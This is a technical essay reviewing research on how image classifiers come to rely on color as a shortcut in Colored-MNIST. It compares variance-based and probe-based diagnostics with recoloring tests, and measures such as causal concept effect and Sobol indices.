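In Arjovsky and colleagues' two training sets combined, color matches the label 85% of the time, a correlation of 0.7, and the digit matches it 75% of the time, a correlation of 0.5. The correlation between color and digit, r, is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. These correlations give weights of p = 0.60 for color and q = 0.29 for digit.

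When color and digit agree, the output is 0.60 + 0.29 = 0.89 in their shared direction. When they disagree, it is 0.60 − 0.29 = 0.31 in the direction of color. The classifier therefore follows color on every image, and the digit only changes the size of the output.

As before, the variances of color and digit affect only how quickly the model reaches this solution. To see what happens when only the labels change, suppose we keep the match rate at 90% and flip different fractions of the labels before coloring the images:

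| Labels flipped | Accuracy of color | Accuracy of digit | p (color) | q (digit) | Color share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 100% | 0 | 1 | 25.4% |
| 5% | 90% | 95% | 0.32 | 0.67 | 25.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 25.3% |
| 25% | 90% | 75% | 0.71 | 0.21 | 25.2% |

The model switches from digit to color when more than 10% of the labels are flipped, because color is then the better predictor. Color's share of the variance changes by only 0.2 points over the whole range, falling slightly as the model relies more on color.

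The experiments agree with the model at both ends. They also differ in image size and training details, so they don't isolate the effect of the labels as cleanly as the calculation does. Still, the difference between at most 29% and about 89% is large and in the direction the model predicts.

### Could the gap between the shares do better?

The gap between the two shares that Li and colleagues compared does distinguish the two versions. It is 8.8 points with their clean labels and about 21 points with flipped labels, and the classifier relies more on color in the version with the larger gap.

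The gap is a poor guide to how much the classifier relies on color. It is large in the flipped version because color and digit are less correlated there, and it would be zero if they were perfectly correlated, however much the classifier relied on color.

Hong and colleagues tested this extreme case, with every color reversed in the test data. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random image from one class higher than a random image from the other. On this test, a model that used only the digit would have an AUC near 1, and one that used only color would have an AUC near 0.

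Raising the strength of the penalty on the model's weights from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the AUC by nearly 0.9, so the AUC must have been about 0.1 or lower with the weaker penalty. The model therefore went from following color almost completely to following the digit almost completely, on the same data. Both rules fit the training images perfectly, so even a modest penalty could determine which one the model learned.

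This was a linear model that took features from other networks as input instead of pixels. Fifty of the features came from a network that Hong and colleagues trained to recognize the digit group on randomly colored images, and fifty came from a network trained to recognize color. The rest came from a general-purpose image network. The penalties fell mainly on features outside the first fifty, so the method depended on knowing in advance which features represented the digit. In separate tests on artificial data, penalties that worked in a linear model failed in a small neural network. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that penalties would fix an ordinary Colored-MNIST classifier, but it does show that a model can rely on color when the gap between the shares is zero.

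### Larger networks can rely on color more

Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, compared a very simple model with a deep one. The simple model was softmax regression, which gives each digit a score by adding up weighted pixel values. The deep one was ResNet-56, a network with 56 layers. They trained both on colored digits and on ordinary MNIST, and tested them on both kinds of image. The accuracies are averages over ten runs:

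| Model | Trained on plain, tested on plain | Trained on plain, tested on colored | Trained on colored, tested on colored | Trained on colored, tested on plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 90.8% | 89.9% | 97.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-56 | 99.6% | 96.9% | 99.9% | 38.4% |

ResNet-56 did better than softmax regression in every column except the last. Training on colored digits instead of plain ones lowered ResNet-56's score on the plain test by 61 points, compared with 29 points for softmax regression. The results varied a lot between runs (standard deviations of 12.8 and 8.2 points), but the difference between the models is too large to be explained by chance.

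ResNet-56 could learn the digits, since it read almost all of them correctly after ordinary training. With color available, learning them would have helped little in training. This fits the experiments on artificial data in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, where deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the more available feature.

The plain test removes color, while the conflict-image tests set it against the digit, so they measure slightly different things. The plain test may favor softmax regression, whose score is a sum. On a gray digit, the contributions from the color channels may partly cancel, leaving shape to determine the prediction. A deep network combines the channels in more complicated ways, so its response to missing color is harder to predict.

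Dagaev and colleagues also propose using the simple model's performance as a warning sign. ResNet-56 beat the simple model by almost 9 points on plain digits, but by only 2.9 points on colored digits. If a model that simple does nearly as well as a deep network, the data probably contain an easy cue, although the task could also just be easy. The check doesn't require knowing what the cue is.

They found an even stronger effect in photographs. They gave each of the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet its own artistic style, then trained a simple network and a deeper one on these images. The networks scored 70.1% and 88.0% on new images in the same styles, but only 0.7% and 0.5% on the original photographs, about the same as guessing.

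### Learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of each weight change. In the two-coefficient model, it affects only how long training takes, as long as the steps are small. In real networks, it can also affect which feature the trained classifier uses.

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a version of Colored-MNIST in which 2.5% of the training images were conflict images. They trained each network until it fit the whole training set, then tested it on images in which color and label were unrelated. Higher learning rates gave better test accuracy, up to the point where training became unstable.

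Learning rate affected test accuracy more in some networks than in others. The gap between the best and worst learning rates was about 4 points for a fully connected network, 23 points for ResNet18 and 31 points for ResNet50. So a large network doesn't have to rely heavily on color, but how it is trained matters more than it does for a smaller network.

Barsbey and colleagues trace the effect to very confident mistakes. Early in training, the network follows color and misclassifies the conflict images. A high learning rate makes its scores grow quickly, so it assigns very high probability to its answers, including the wrong ones. Cross-entropy loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

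We can work this out for two labels. If the score of the network's answer is ahead of the other label's by m, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)) when the answer is right and log(1 + e^m) when it is wrong. Suppose the network follows color on every image, with 2.5% conflict images:

| Lead, m | Loss on a matching image | Loss on a conflict image | Part of the total loss from conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|
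| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 5.007 | 95% |

Most of the loss comes from images whose color predicts the label correctly while the network is unsure, but once it is confident, almost all of the loss comes from the few images whose color mispredicts the label. Training then mostly pushes the network to correct its errors on those conflict images. This is similar to giving them extra weight, except that nobody has to identify them first. With a low learning rate, the push is weaker, and the network can keep the color rule while it gradually memorizes the exceptions.

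To check this account, Barsbey and colleagues tracked the share of the loss that came from conflict images during training and recorded its maximum. In ResNet18, this maximum correlated strongly with final test accuracy. That supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a high learning rate could affect both in other ways. They also varied batch size, momentum and penalties on the weights, and tried two alternative training methods. High learning rates matched or beat these at combining good test accuracy with use of the core feature and a network that is easy to compress.

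All the networks in the learning-rate comparison saw the same training images, so the color share of variance was the same for all of them. Changing only the learning rate still changed ResNet50's accuracy by 31 points.

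## Does variance inside the trained network show what it uses?

Variance inside the trained network does not by itself show what the network uses. The network's answers can depend on a feature that accounts for very little of that variance and be unaffected by one that accounts for most of it. Still, measuring variance inside the network is more useful than measuring it in the pixels, because training changes the network's activations but not the pixels.

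### From pixels to activations

Each neuron in the first hidden layer of a fully connected network multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The result is the neuron's *activation* for that image. Each later hidden layer does the same with the activations of the layer before it, and the output layer turns the last set of activations into an answer. One network that Li and colleagues trained has 32 neurons in its last hidden layer, so each image becomes a list of 32 numbers there.

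Equation 13 works on these lists as it does on lists of pixel values. In a hidden layer, researchers usually call a feature's between-group share the *variance explained* by that feature. They calculate it by regression, predicting each activation from the value of the feature and dividing the variance of the predictions by the total variance. For a feature with two values, the best prediction for an image is the average of its group, so the two calculations give the same result.

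Correlated features are a problem here too. If a hidden layer contained information only about color, the digit group would still seem to explain 64% as much variance as color when r = 0.8. Measuring the activations on randomly colored images avoids this.

A *linear probe* works in the opposite direction, predicting the feature from the activations. It is a separate linear classifier, and training it doesn't change the network. Its accuracy measures how easy the feature is to read, which can differ greatly from how much variance the feature explains. In the earlier example of two noisy pixels, feature Q had a ninth of feature P's share of the variance but was far easier to read.

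Neither measurement involves the weights that come after the layer, and those weights determine whether a feature affects the answer.

### Two features that matter equally

To test whether variance reflects importance, we need a network in which we already know how important each feature is. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, built such networks. Each input was a list of zeros and ones, and a network with four hidden layers gave two separate answers about it:

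- The easy feature was a single value, zero or one, copied into four positions in the list.
- The hard feature was whether the sum of four other positions was odd or even.

The rest of the list was random noise. The two features were independent, and each split the inputs evenly. By the end of training, the network gave both outputs perfectly on new inputs. Each feature determined one output, so the two features mattered equally.

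As in the earlier four-point example, equation 13 would give the hard feature a 0% share of the input variance, because the odd and even groups have the same average. This share therefore does not show that the network could learn the feature perfectly.

Lampinen and colleagues then measured the variance in the last hidden layer, which had 64 neurons. The easy feature explained far more of it than the hard one. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters that matched the easy feature, with almost no trace of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still got the easy feature right every time but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard feature. Someone who saw only the plot could wrongly conclude that the network computed only the easy feature.

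The easy feature's variance also kept growing long after the network had mastered that feature. Much of the growth came while the network was improving fastest on the hard feature. A feature's variance can therefore rise even when the network is no longer learning that feature.

### When the hard feature comes first

The easy feature might explain more variance because the network learns it first, or because it is simpler. To separate these explanations, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone until they had mastered it, then added the easy one. The hard feature explained more variance at first, but the easy feature soon overtook it. The easy feature still finished ahead, though by less than when the networks learned both features together.

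Part of the remaining gap came from how they measured the hard feature. A network can compute whether a sum is odd in several ways, each with its own intermediate steps. With two inputs, for example, it might compute "at least one is 1" and "both are 1" and then combine the results. These intermediate results add variance, but sorting the inputs into odd and even misses most of that variance.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore also grouped the inputs by all 16 possible patterns of the four relevant positions, which captures anything a neuron computes from those positions alone. The gap stayed large in networks that had learned both features together, but it vanished in networks that had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases it reversed slightly in favor of the hard feature.

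The same correction makes sense for Colored-MNIST. Grouping the activations by all ten digits would capture variance between individual digits within the low and high groups, which a comparison of low and high digits misses.

Other details of training also changed how much variance each feature explained, without changing what the network could do. A feature present in 10% of the inputs explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%, although the network was perfectly accurate on both. Deeper networks had larger gaps in variance between easy and hard features. *Dropout*, which switches off random neurons during training, could make the hard feature explain slightly more variance than the easy one by the end of training, but only with some methods of updating the weights.

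### Color and shape in image networks

Lampinen and colleagues also trained networks to report the color, texture and shape of an object in an image, with ten possibilities for each. They used plain convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and ResNets, which also have connections that skip over layers.

In the last layer before the classifier, color explained the most variance in the plain networks, while shape explained the most in the ResNets. Both kinds of network learned color first and shape last, so the feature that a network learns first doesn't always explain the most variance in the finished network.

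The result for ResNets also depended on the task. When each feature had only two classes and the image contained two extra objects that the network could ignore, color and texture explained more variance than shape. A large share of variance explained by color inside a Colored-MNIST classifier could therefore reflect the network's design or the number of classes, as well as any use the classifier makes of color.

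### Present, readable and unused

A hidden layer with two neurons, U and V, is enough to show how variance and use can come apart. Let c be the color code and d the digit code, each +1 or −1, and suppose the two are uncorrelated. Measured from their averages, the activations are

U = 4c + d

V = 4c − d.

Color accounts for 16/17 of the variance, or 94%, and the digit group for the other 6%. A linear probe can read either one perfectly. Now compare two output layers that could follow this hidden layer:

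| Output layer | Result | Change in output when color flips | Change in output when digit group flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| (U + V) / 8 | c | 2 | 0 |
| (U − V) / 2 | d | 0 | 2 |

One classifier uses only color and the other uses only the digit. Their hidden activations are identical, so their variance shares, plots and probe results are too. In the digit classifier, color is easy to read from the activations and has 16 times the digit's variance, but it cancels out in the subtraction.

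A feature in a hidden layer can also be lost before it reaches the output. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proves that a feature can be linearly readable in one layer without affecting the output. A later layer might give the feature zero weight, or that layer's neurons might have thresholds so high that they output zero for every image.

A network can also use a feature that a linear probe fails to find. In the four-point example, no linear probe can read the class from the two pixel values, but a network can compute the class in a later layer and base its answer on it. A failed probe therefore shows only that the feature isn't available in linear form at that point in the network.

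### Colored clothes

Walker and colleagues tested how readable color is in networks trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small gray images of clothing in ten classes. They tinted the images with ten colors and varied the correlation between color and class from none to complete. At each of six correlation levels, they trained five convolutional networks to classify the clothing. They then trained linear probes to read the color from the activations entering the two-layer classifier at the end of each network.

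The probes could read the color even when it was random and so didn't help identify the clothes. This isn't surprising, because a simple feature can be readable inside a network before any training. In the experiment with zeros and ones, Lampinen and colleagues could read the easy feature from the last hidden layer of an *untrained* network with at least 98% accuracy. So being able to read color inside a Colored-MNIST classifier is not by itself evidence that training taught the classifier to use it.

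Walker and colleagues instead propose probing how much the sum of the network's outputs would change if each activation changed slightly. They calculate this for each image and call the resulting list of numbers a "centroid", which is unrelated to the group averages in equation 13. Color was readable from these lists only to the extent that it was correlated with the type of clothing.

Their measure tracks how useful color is better than ordinary activations do, but it can still miss a feature the network uses. In the two-neuron example, the classifier that follows color multiplies both activations by 1/8 for every image, so its list is always (1/8, 1/8). No probe could read color from a constant list, even though color determines every answer.

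### Retraining only the last layer

If the same hidden layer can support both a color classifier and a digit classifier, we might be able to fix a network that relies on a shortcut by replacing only its last layer. Kirichenko and co-authors developed a method that does this, called *deep feature reweighting*. It keeps the earlier layers unchanged and fits a new last layer on a balanced set of images, in which the shortcut does not predict the label. In the two-neuron example, this would replace (U + V) / 8 with (U − V) / 2.

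Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, examined how the method affects individual neurons. One of their data sets contained photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the training images had a colored patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. The networks therefore tended to use a patch as evidence that a lesion was benign.

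Each neuron got a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the image area it responded to was covered by the patch. In a ResNet-18 network, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Some neurons responded almost entirely to the patch and others to the lesion. Neurons in the middle of the range shifted between the two from image to image.

Le and colleagues also applied the method to a second kind of network, a vision transformer, and to the Waterbirds photographs. The table gives the accuracy on whichever group of images each network handled worst, and the average neuron score:

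| Network and data | Worst-group accuracy before | Worst-group accuracy after | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, skin lesions | 37% | 71% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 46% | 82% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Vision transformer, skin lesions | 16% | 76% | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Vision transformer, Waterbirds | 66% | 86% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Accuracy rose sharply while the average scores barely changed. In ResNet-18 on the skin lesions, the method set 80% of the last layer's weights to zero, but it did not single out the neurons that responded to the patch. Le and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from combining the neurons differently. When they instead switched off every neuron with a score above 0.7, accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch rose only from 37% to 40%.

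The two-neuron example shows that switching off a mostly-color neuron can make a classifier rely more on color. Both neurons are mostly color, but if we switch off V in the digit classifier, the output becomes (4c + d) / 2. The color in U no longer cancels, so the classifier follows color on every conflict image.

Le and colleagues found this kind of overlap deeper in the network too. After they removed a set of connections that handled the patch, the patch hardly affected the answers. But accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to about 49%, so those connections had also been helping the network recognize cancer.

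The score requires the shortcut and the core feature to be in different parts of the image, so it would not work for Colored-MNIST, where the same pixels carry both the digit's color and its shape.

### Hidden variance affects later learning

Hidden variance influences what a new output layer learns, although it doesn't show how an existing one uses a feature. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of their finished networks, using a new label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on both features equally when both were weak predictors, but much more on the easy one when both were strong predictors.

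The two-coefficient model suggests why. Suppose each feature has a correlation of ρ with the new label, and the features are correlated with each other only because both predict it. The correlation between them is then ρ². The easy feature has more variance, so the new classifier learns it first, and its coefficient rises to about ρ. The classifier learns the hard feature from the average product of that feature and the remaining error, which by then has dropped from ρ to ρ − ρ³, a fraction 1 − ρ² of its original value.

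If each feature is right 60% of the time, ρ is 0.2, and 96% of the original push toward the hard feature remains after the classifier learns the easy one. If each is right 95% of the time, ρ is 0.9, and only 19% remains.

When someone reuses a Colored-MNIST network, a new output layer trained on data where color predicts the label could quickly start using color again, even if the original output layer ignored it.

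### Gradient plots after training

Li and colleagues looked inside their trained networks by plotting the first two principal components of the images' gradients instead of their activations.

After full-batch training, the plot still clearly separated red images from green ones but partly mixed low and high digits. After mini-batch training, it separated the digit groups well and mixed the colors. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that full-batch training keeps strengthening a part of the network that detects color, while mini-batch training captures the digit.

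But the full-batch network still followed the digit on at least 71% of conflict images, so the clearest pattern in its gradients did not decide most of its answers.

Some of the color separation would appear regardless of what the network used. In a linear network, the gradient is the image itself, so the plot would look the same before and after training, and whether the classifier used only color or only the digit. Networks with hidden layers keep part of this effect, because the gradient for a first-layer weight is a pixel value multiplied by another factor. Without the noise that Li and colleagues added to the images, a red image would therefore have a gradient of zero for every weight attached to the green channel.

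The mixing of digits in the plot is also weak evidence, because Lampinen and colleagues' networks computed the hard feature perfectly even though it was nearly invisible in the first two components of their activations.

The contrast between the two plots is more informative, because both networks received the same kind of images. It suggests that the two ways of training left the networks in different states. But the networks behaved more alike than the plots make it seem, since both got most conflict images right.

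### Four neurons out of 32

Li and colleagues also looked directly for separate color and digit parts. They trained a classifier on Colored-MNIST, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer twice, once to predict the digit and once to predict the color. Both times they added an *L1 penalty*, which grows with the total size of the weights and so pushes most of them to zero.

Only four of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer kept a role, three for the digit (neurons 1, 10 and 27) and one for color (neuron 14). Li and colleagues conclude that this validates their hypothesis that different neurons model different features.

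The result suggests that a new output layer can read color and digit from different small sets of neurons. It doesn't show that the other 28 neurons lack this information, because an L1 penalty favors neurons with large activations. If color shifts one neuron's activation by 2 in either direction and another's by 1, reading color from the first takes half as much weight. The penalized layer will therefore use the first neuron and give the second zero weight, although both carry the same information.

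The result also doesn't show that the three digit neurons are free of color. In the two-neuron example, color accounts for 94% of the variance in each of U and V, but a sparse readout would still select them as the digit neurons because reading the digit requires both.

Lampinen and colleagues found a similar overlap in the individual neurons of one of their networks. The neurons that came to carry the most information about the hard feature were the ones that had carried the most about the easy feature at the start. Most neurons continued to vary more with the easy feature than with the hard one. Li and colleagues cite this work to support the idea that networks often form distinct subnetworks, but the overlap is evidence against a clean division. The comparison with Colored-MNIST isn't exact, because Lampinen and colleagues' network had to report both features and a Colored-MNIST classifier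 reports only one label.

Li and colleagues hypothesize that the neurons of the whole network divide into a color set and a digit set, and assume that the connections between the sets matter little in the long run. The readouts also involve only the last hidden layer, so they can't show whether color and digit follow separate paths through the earlier layers.

Finally, both readouts replaced the original output layer, so they don't show how the classifier used these neurons. The classifier might have given neuron 14 a large weight or almost none. Holding that neuron at a fixed value in the original classifier and counting how many answers on conflict images changed would show how much those answers depended on it.

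## How can reliance on color be measured directly?

We can measure reliance on color by changing only the color of an image and checking whether the trained classifier's answer changes. This test covers every step between the image and the answer, while pixel variances, hidden activations and gradient plots each leave some out.

### The recoloring test

The test has four steps:

1. Take a gray test digit and make a red version and a green version.
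2. Run both versions through the trained classifier.
3. Record whether the two answers differ.
4. Repeat for every test digit, and divide the number of changed answers by the number of digits.

A result of 0% means switching the color never changes the model's answer, and 100% means it always does. The match rate of the test set doesn't matter, because every digit appears once in each color.

Colored-MNIST is unusually well suited to this test because its creator colors finished gray images, so we can just as easily give the same image the other color. For this reason, *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) calls the data set "essentially a causal effect estimation task."

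*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) defines a closely related measure. The causal concept effect of color is the classifier's average output when we make every image one color, minus its average output when we make every image the other. The paper tests this measure on images of a single red or green bar, labeled by whether the bar is horizontal or vertical. When 90% of horizontal bars were red and 90% of vertical bars were green, a network with enough training data gave the same answer for a bar in either color, so the effect of color was zero.

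The network did use color when the correlation was stronger. The effect was 0.47 at a match rate of 98% and 0.58 at 99%, out of a maximum of 1. Half the bars were red in each case, so color's share of the pixel variance would have barely changed.

Goyal and colleagues also calculated a simpler measure that requires no recoloring, the average output on red images minus the average on green ones. At a match rate of 60%, it was 0.21, although the effect of color was zero. A classifier that used only the direction of the bar would get 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, because red bars are horizontal more often than green ones. On Colored-MNIST with clean labels and a 90% match rate, a perfect digit classifier would get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The simpler measure therefore mostly reflects the correlation in the data.

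On a version of MNIST with ten digit classes and 13 possible colors, the effect of color was between 0.058 and 0.094, depending on how much the colors varied within each digit. The maximum on this scale is 0.2, so color had at most about half of its possible effect. A deep network relied on color more than a small one did, which agrees with the comparison by Dagaev and colleagues.

Counting changed answers reveals changes that cancel out in an average effect. Suppose turning a digit green moves the answer from "low" to "high" for half the digits and from "high" to "low" for the rest. Every answer changes, but the average effect is zero.

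### Changed answers and errors on conflict images

Accuracy on conflict images is easier to calculate, because it needs only ordinary test images and their labels. But it counts every misread digit as a case of following color. Testing each digit in both colors separates the two, as in this made-up example with 1,000 digits:

| Result for one digit | Number of digits |
|---|---|
| Right in both colors | 900 |
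| Right only in the matching color | 80 |
| Right only in the conflicting color | 5 |
| Wrong in both colors | 15 |

The error rate on conflict images is (80 + 15) / 1,000 = 9.5%. The rate of changed answers is (80 + 5) / 1,000 = 8.5%. The error rate includes the 15 digits that the classifier gets wrong in both colors, although color made no difference to them.

If we know only the error rates on conflict images and on matching images, we can say only that the rate of changed answers lies between their difference and their sum. Here the error rates are 9.5% on conflict images and 2% on matching images, so the range is 7.5% to 11.5%.

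Recoloring also uses all 10,000 test digits, whereas only about 1,000 of the test images are conflict images when the match rate is 90%. For a rate near 10%, the larger sample reduces the standard error from about 0.9 percentage points to 0.3.

### The pairwise definition

The definition of shortcut bias by Li and colleagues, their Definition 3, compares pairs of different images instead of two versions of the same image. Let f be the classifier's answer and Y the correct label. Let δ be 1 if the two values in its brackets are equal and 0 if they are not. For a pair of images X and X′, the score is

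δ(f(X), f(X′)) − δ(Y(X), Y(X′)).

As before, S(color) is the average score over pairs with different colors but the same digit group, and S(digit) is the average score over pairs with the same color but different digit groups. The shortcut bias is (S(digit) − S(color)) / 2.

With clean labels, the second δ is always 1 for the pairs in S(color) and always 0 for the pairs in S(digit). The bias is therefore the average of two probabilities:

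- The probability that two images of the same digit group get different answers when their colors differ.
- The probability that two images of different digit groups get the same answer when their colors match.

Both kinds of pair contain exactly one conflict image. For example, a red 2 and a green 3 both show low digits, but only the green 3 is a conflict image. If the classifier is right on every matching image, a pair adds to the bias only when the classifier gets the conflict image wrong.

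This is the idea behind Theorem 25, which proves that the shortcut bias equals the error rate on conflict images under three conditions:

- The classifier is right on every image whose color and digit agree.
- Each label applies to half of all images.
- Each label applies to half of the conflict images.

The theorem also requires the digit group to always give the correct label, so it doesn't cover the flipped labels used by Arjovsky and colleagues. MNIST comes close enough to meeting the two conditions on balance. The first condition is the most likely to fail, since real classifiers misread some digits regardless of color.

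We can work out how much this matters. If the error rate is m on matching images and c on conflict images, and both rates are the same for low and high digits, the bias is

m + c − 2mc.

For the classifier in the table, the shortcut bias is 0.02 + 0.095 − 0.004, or about 11.1%, compared with 9.5% for errors on conflict images and 8.5% for changed answers. A classifier that ignores color and misreads 2% of digits has a shortcut bias of 3.9%, so Definition 3 counts color as a shortcut even though the classifier doesn't use it. Only the recoloring test gives the correct value of zero for this classifier.

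Li and colleagues use the error rate on conflict images in their experiments. They also track the error rate on matching images, which they describe as the approximation error between the two measures. That description is roughly right when c is small, because the measures differ by m(1 − 2c).

The last formula in their appendix doesn't match this description. In the text, the measure is 1 minus the accuracy on conflict images, but the printed formula adds up the cases where f equals Y, which are the correct answers. It would give 80% for a classifier that followed color on 20% of conflict images. This is probably a misprint. If the formula were right, smaller batches would have made the network worse on conflict images, the reverse of their finding. That would be hard to reconcile with the higher overall test accuracy of their mini-batch network.

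### Decomposing the output score

Variance decomposition can also measure reliance on color if we apply it to the classifier's output instead of the pixels. A two-label network usually calculates a single score, where a positive score means "low" and a negative score means "high". If every test digit appears in both colors, color is uncorrelated with everything else about the image, and the shares of the score's variance add up to 100%.

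For each digit, take the average of its red score and its green score, and half the difference between them (red minus green). The variance of the scores then has three parts:

- **Color:** the square of the average half-difference.
- **Image:** the variance of the averages. We can split this further into a part for the digit group and a part for everything else, such as handwriting.
- **Interaction:** the variance of the half-differences, which is above zero when color affects some digits more than others.

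Dividing each part of the variance by the total variance gives *Sobol indices*. The ordinary index for color is the share due to color alone, and its *total index* also includes the share due to the interaction between color and digit. Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, describe Sobol indices as closely related to analysis of variance.

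According to *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods* (2024), Sobol's method assumes that the inputs are independent, so each digit has to appear in both colors. Otherwise, color's share would include part of the digit's effect, just as the digit group's pixel share included color's effect.

Treating color as a single input also makes the variance easier to divide. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (2020) calculates Sobol indices for a network that classifies MNIST digits, with each of the 784 pixels as a separate input. That gives more than 10^236 possible sets of pixels, each with its own part of the variance. With color and the gray image as the only inputs, there are three parts, and a pair of scores per digit is enough to calculate them.

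The method also works on hidden neurons. Kharyuk and colleagues changed images in several controlled ways at once and calculated how much each change contributed to the variance of each activation. They then checked the results by masking sensitive parts of the network and seeing how its predictions changed.

### A share of output variance is not a rate of changed answers

Suppose a classifier's score is

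score = 1 × color + 2 × digit + 0.5 × color × digit,

where color is +1 for red and −1 for green, and digit is +1 for low and −1 for high. If all four combinations are equally common, the variance is 1² + 2² + 0.5² = 5.25. The shares are 1/5.25 = 19% for color, 4/5.25 = 76% for the digit and 0.25/5.25 = 5% for the interaction. The scores are:

| Digit group | Red | Green | Answer in both colors |
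|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.5 | 0.5 | low |
| High | −1.5 | −2.5 | high |

Color accounts for 19% of the output variance. Switching the color changes every score but never changes an answer.

Subtracting 1 from every score leaves the shares the same, because a constant adds no variance. But green low digits now have a score of −0.5, so the classifier labels them high. Switching the color then changes the answer for every low digit, or half of all digits. The same shares can therefore occur whether switching the color changes 0% or 50% of the answers.

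The shares also depend on the scale of the output. If we convert the original scores to probabilities with the logistic function, color's share falls from 19% to 10%, although every answer stays the same. Rescaling pixels causes the same kind of problem for pixel variance.

We can avoid both problems by decomposing the answers themselves, coded as +1 for "low" and −1 for "high". A digit's two answers, one for each color, have a variance of 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The average of these variances is the numerator of color's total index, and it equals the fraction of answers that change with color. In the shifted example, it is 0.5.

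Decomposing the scores is still useful because it can show when a small disturbance could change a correct answer, which counting changed answers would not. In the original example, green low digits get the right answer with a score of only 0.5, compared with 3.5 for red ones.

### Training a classifier to ignore color

In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) train a classifier to make its output less sensitive to the shortcut. Their method converts each image to a short list of numbers and adds noise to each number in proportion to its correlation with the label. They assume that the numbers most correlated with the label represent the shortcut. The classifier has to answer correctly despite the noise, and training penalizes it when the noise changes its output.

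The assumption is plausible for Colored-MNIST even though the digit group predicts the label better than color does. One number can represent color, while the shape of a digit is probably spread over several numbers, each only weakly correlated with the label. The assumption would fail if one of the numbers represented the digit group directly.

Pal and colleagues also tested Chroma-VAE, Yang and colleagues' method, which tries to separate the shortcut from the rest of the image. It worked well with a classifier that compares each image with its nearest neighbors, but much of the benefit disappeared with logistic regression or a small neural network. Pal and colleagues explain that the method only shrinks the shortcut instead of removing it. A small feature hardly affects the distance between images, but a network can make up for the feature's small size with larger weights. Reducing the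 variance of color is therefore not enough to stop every classifier from using it.

### Images unlike the training data

Recoloring works best when the new images resemble some of the training images. At a 90% match rate, the training set contains thousands of green low digits and red high digits. At 100%, it contains none, so a changed answer could mean either that the network relies on color or that it fails on unfamiliar combinations. With two labels, we can't tell which from one answer, but with ten colors and ten labels, we can check whether the new answer is the digit that goes with the new color.

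In *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, Hinns and Martens (2024) gave the background of each MNIST digit a color that identified the digit. They trained a small network on these images, and it soon reached nearly 100% accuracy on both training and test images. They then changed each background to the color of the next digit. Their table lists a frequency of 100% for the background in all ten classes, which they interpret as a consistent shortcut.

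A *counterfactual frequency table* can also find shortcuts that nobody suspected. The method divides each image into named parts, such as "grass" or "watermark", edits one part at a time, and counts how often editing each named part changes the predicted class. A part is a likely shortcut if editing it often changes the prediction but it shouldn't matter to the task.

Hinns and Martens use a made-up example with horses and zebras to define their percentages as shares of all the class changes found. The MNIST images had only one editable part, the background, so by that definition its share would be 100% even if only one answer changed. Reporting how many images were edited and how many answers changed would remove this ambiguity.

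The result also depends on how the image is edited. Hinns and Martens note that blurring still water may have little effect, while blurring fur can change an image a lot. A blurred watermark may still be recognizable, so filling in the area with a generative model may work better. The method also misses any part of the image that the software for dividing it up doesn't recognize, and one common set of 133 labels has none for watermarks.

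### When there is no clean switch

Swapping two color channels changes a digit's color and nothing else, but we can rarely edit a photograph so precisely. To measure whether a classifier associates doctors with men, for example, we would need the same photograph with a woman in the same clothes and position.

Goyal and colleagues approximate such pairs with a generative model, which learns to produce images with or without a given feature. They checked it on data where they could also make the exact edit. In one test, they pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, so that 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers contained it. The true effect of the object was 0.69. The estimate was 0.65 when the model generated both images of each pair from scratch, but 0.35 when it generated only the altered version of a real photograph.

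The generative model learns from the same correlated data as the classifier. If bicycles usually appear with cars, the model may also add a car when asked for a bicycle, and part of the measured effect would then come from the car. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring the effect of a made-up feature that should have no effect. On colored digits, the measured effect of such a feature was 0.003, close to zero.

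### Conflict and removal

A simpler alternative to switching a cue is to remove it, for example by turning a colored digit gray. Removal and conflict tests can give opposite results for the same classifier. Suppose the score is

score = 1 × color + 0.5 × digit.

On a conflict image, the color outweighs the digit, so the classifier follows color every time. On a gray image, color is 0 and the prediction depends only on the digit, so the classifier is always right. A conflict test therefore shows complete reliance on color and a removal test shows none, because the first measures which cue has more influence when both are present and the second measures whether the classifier can still be accurate without one of them.

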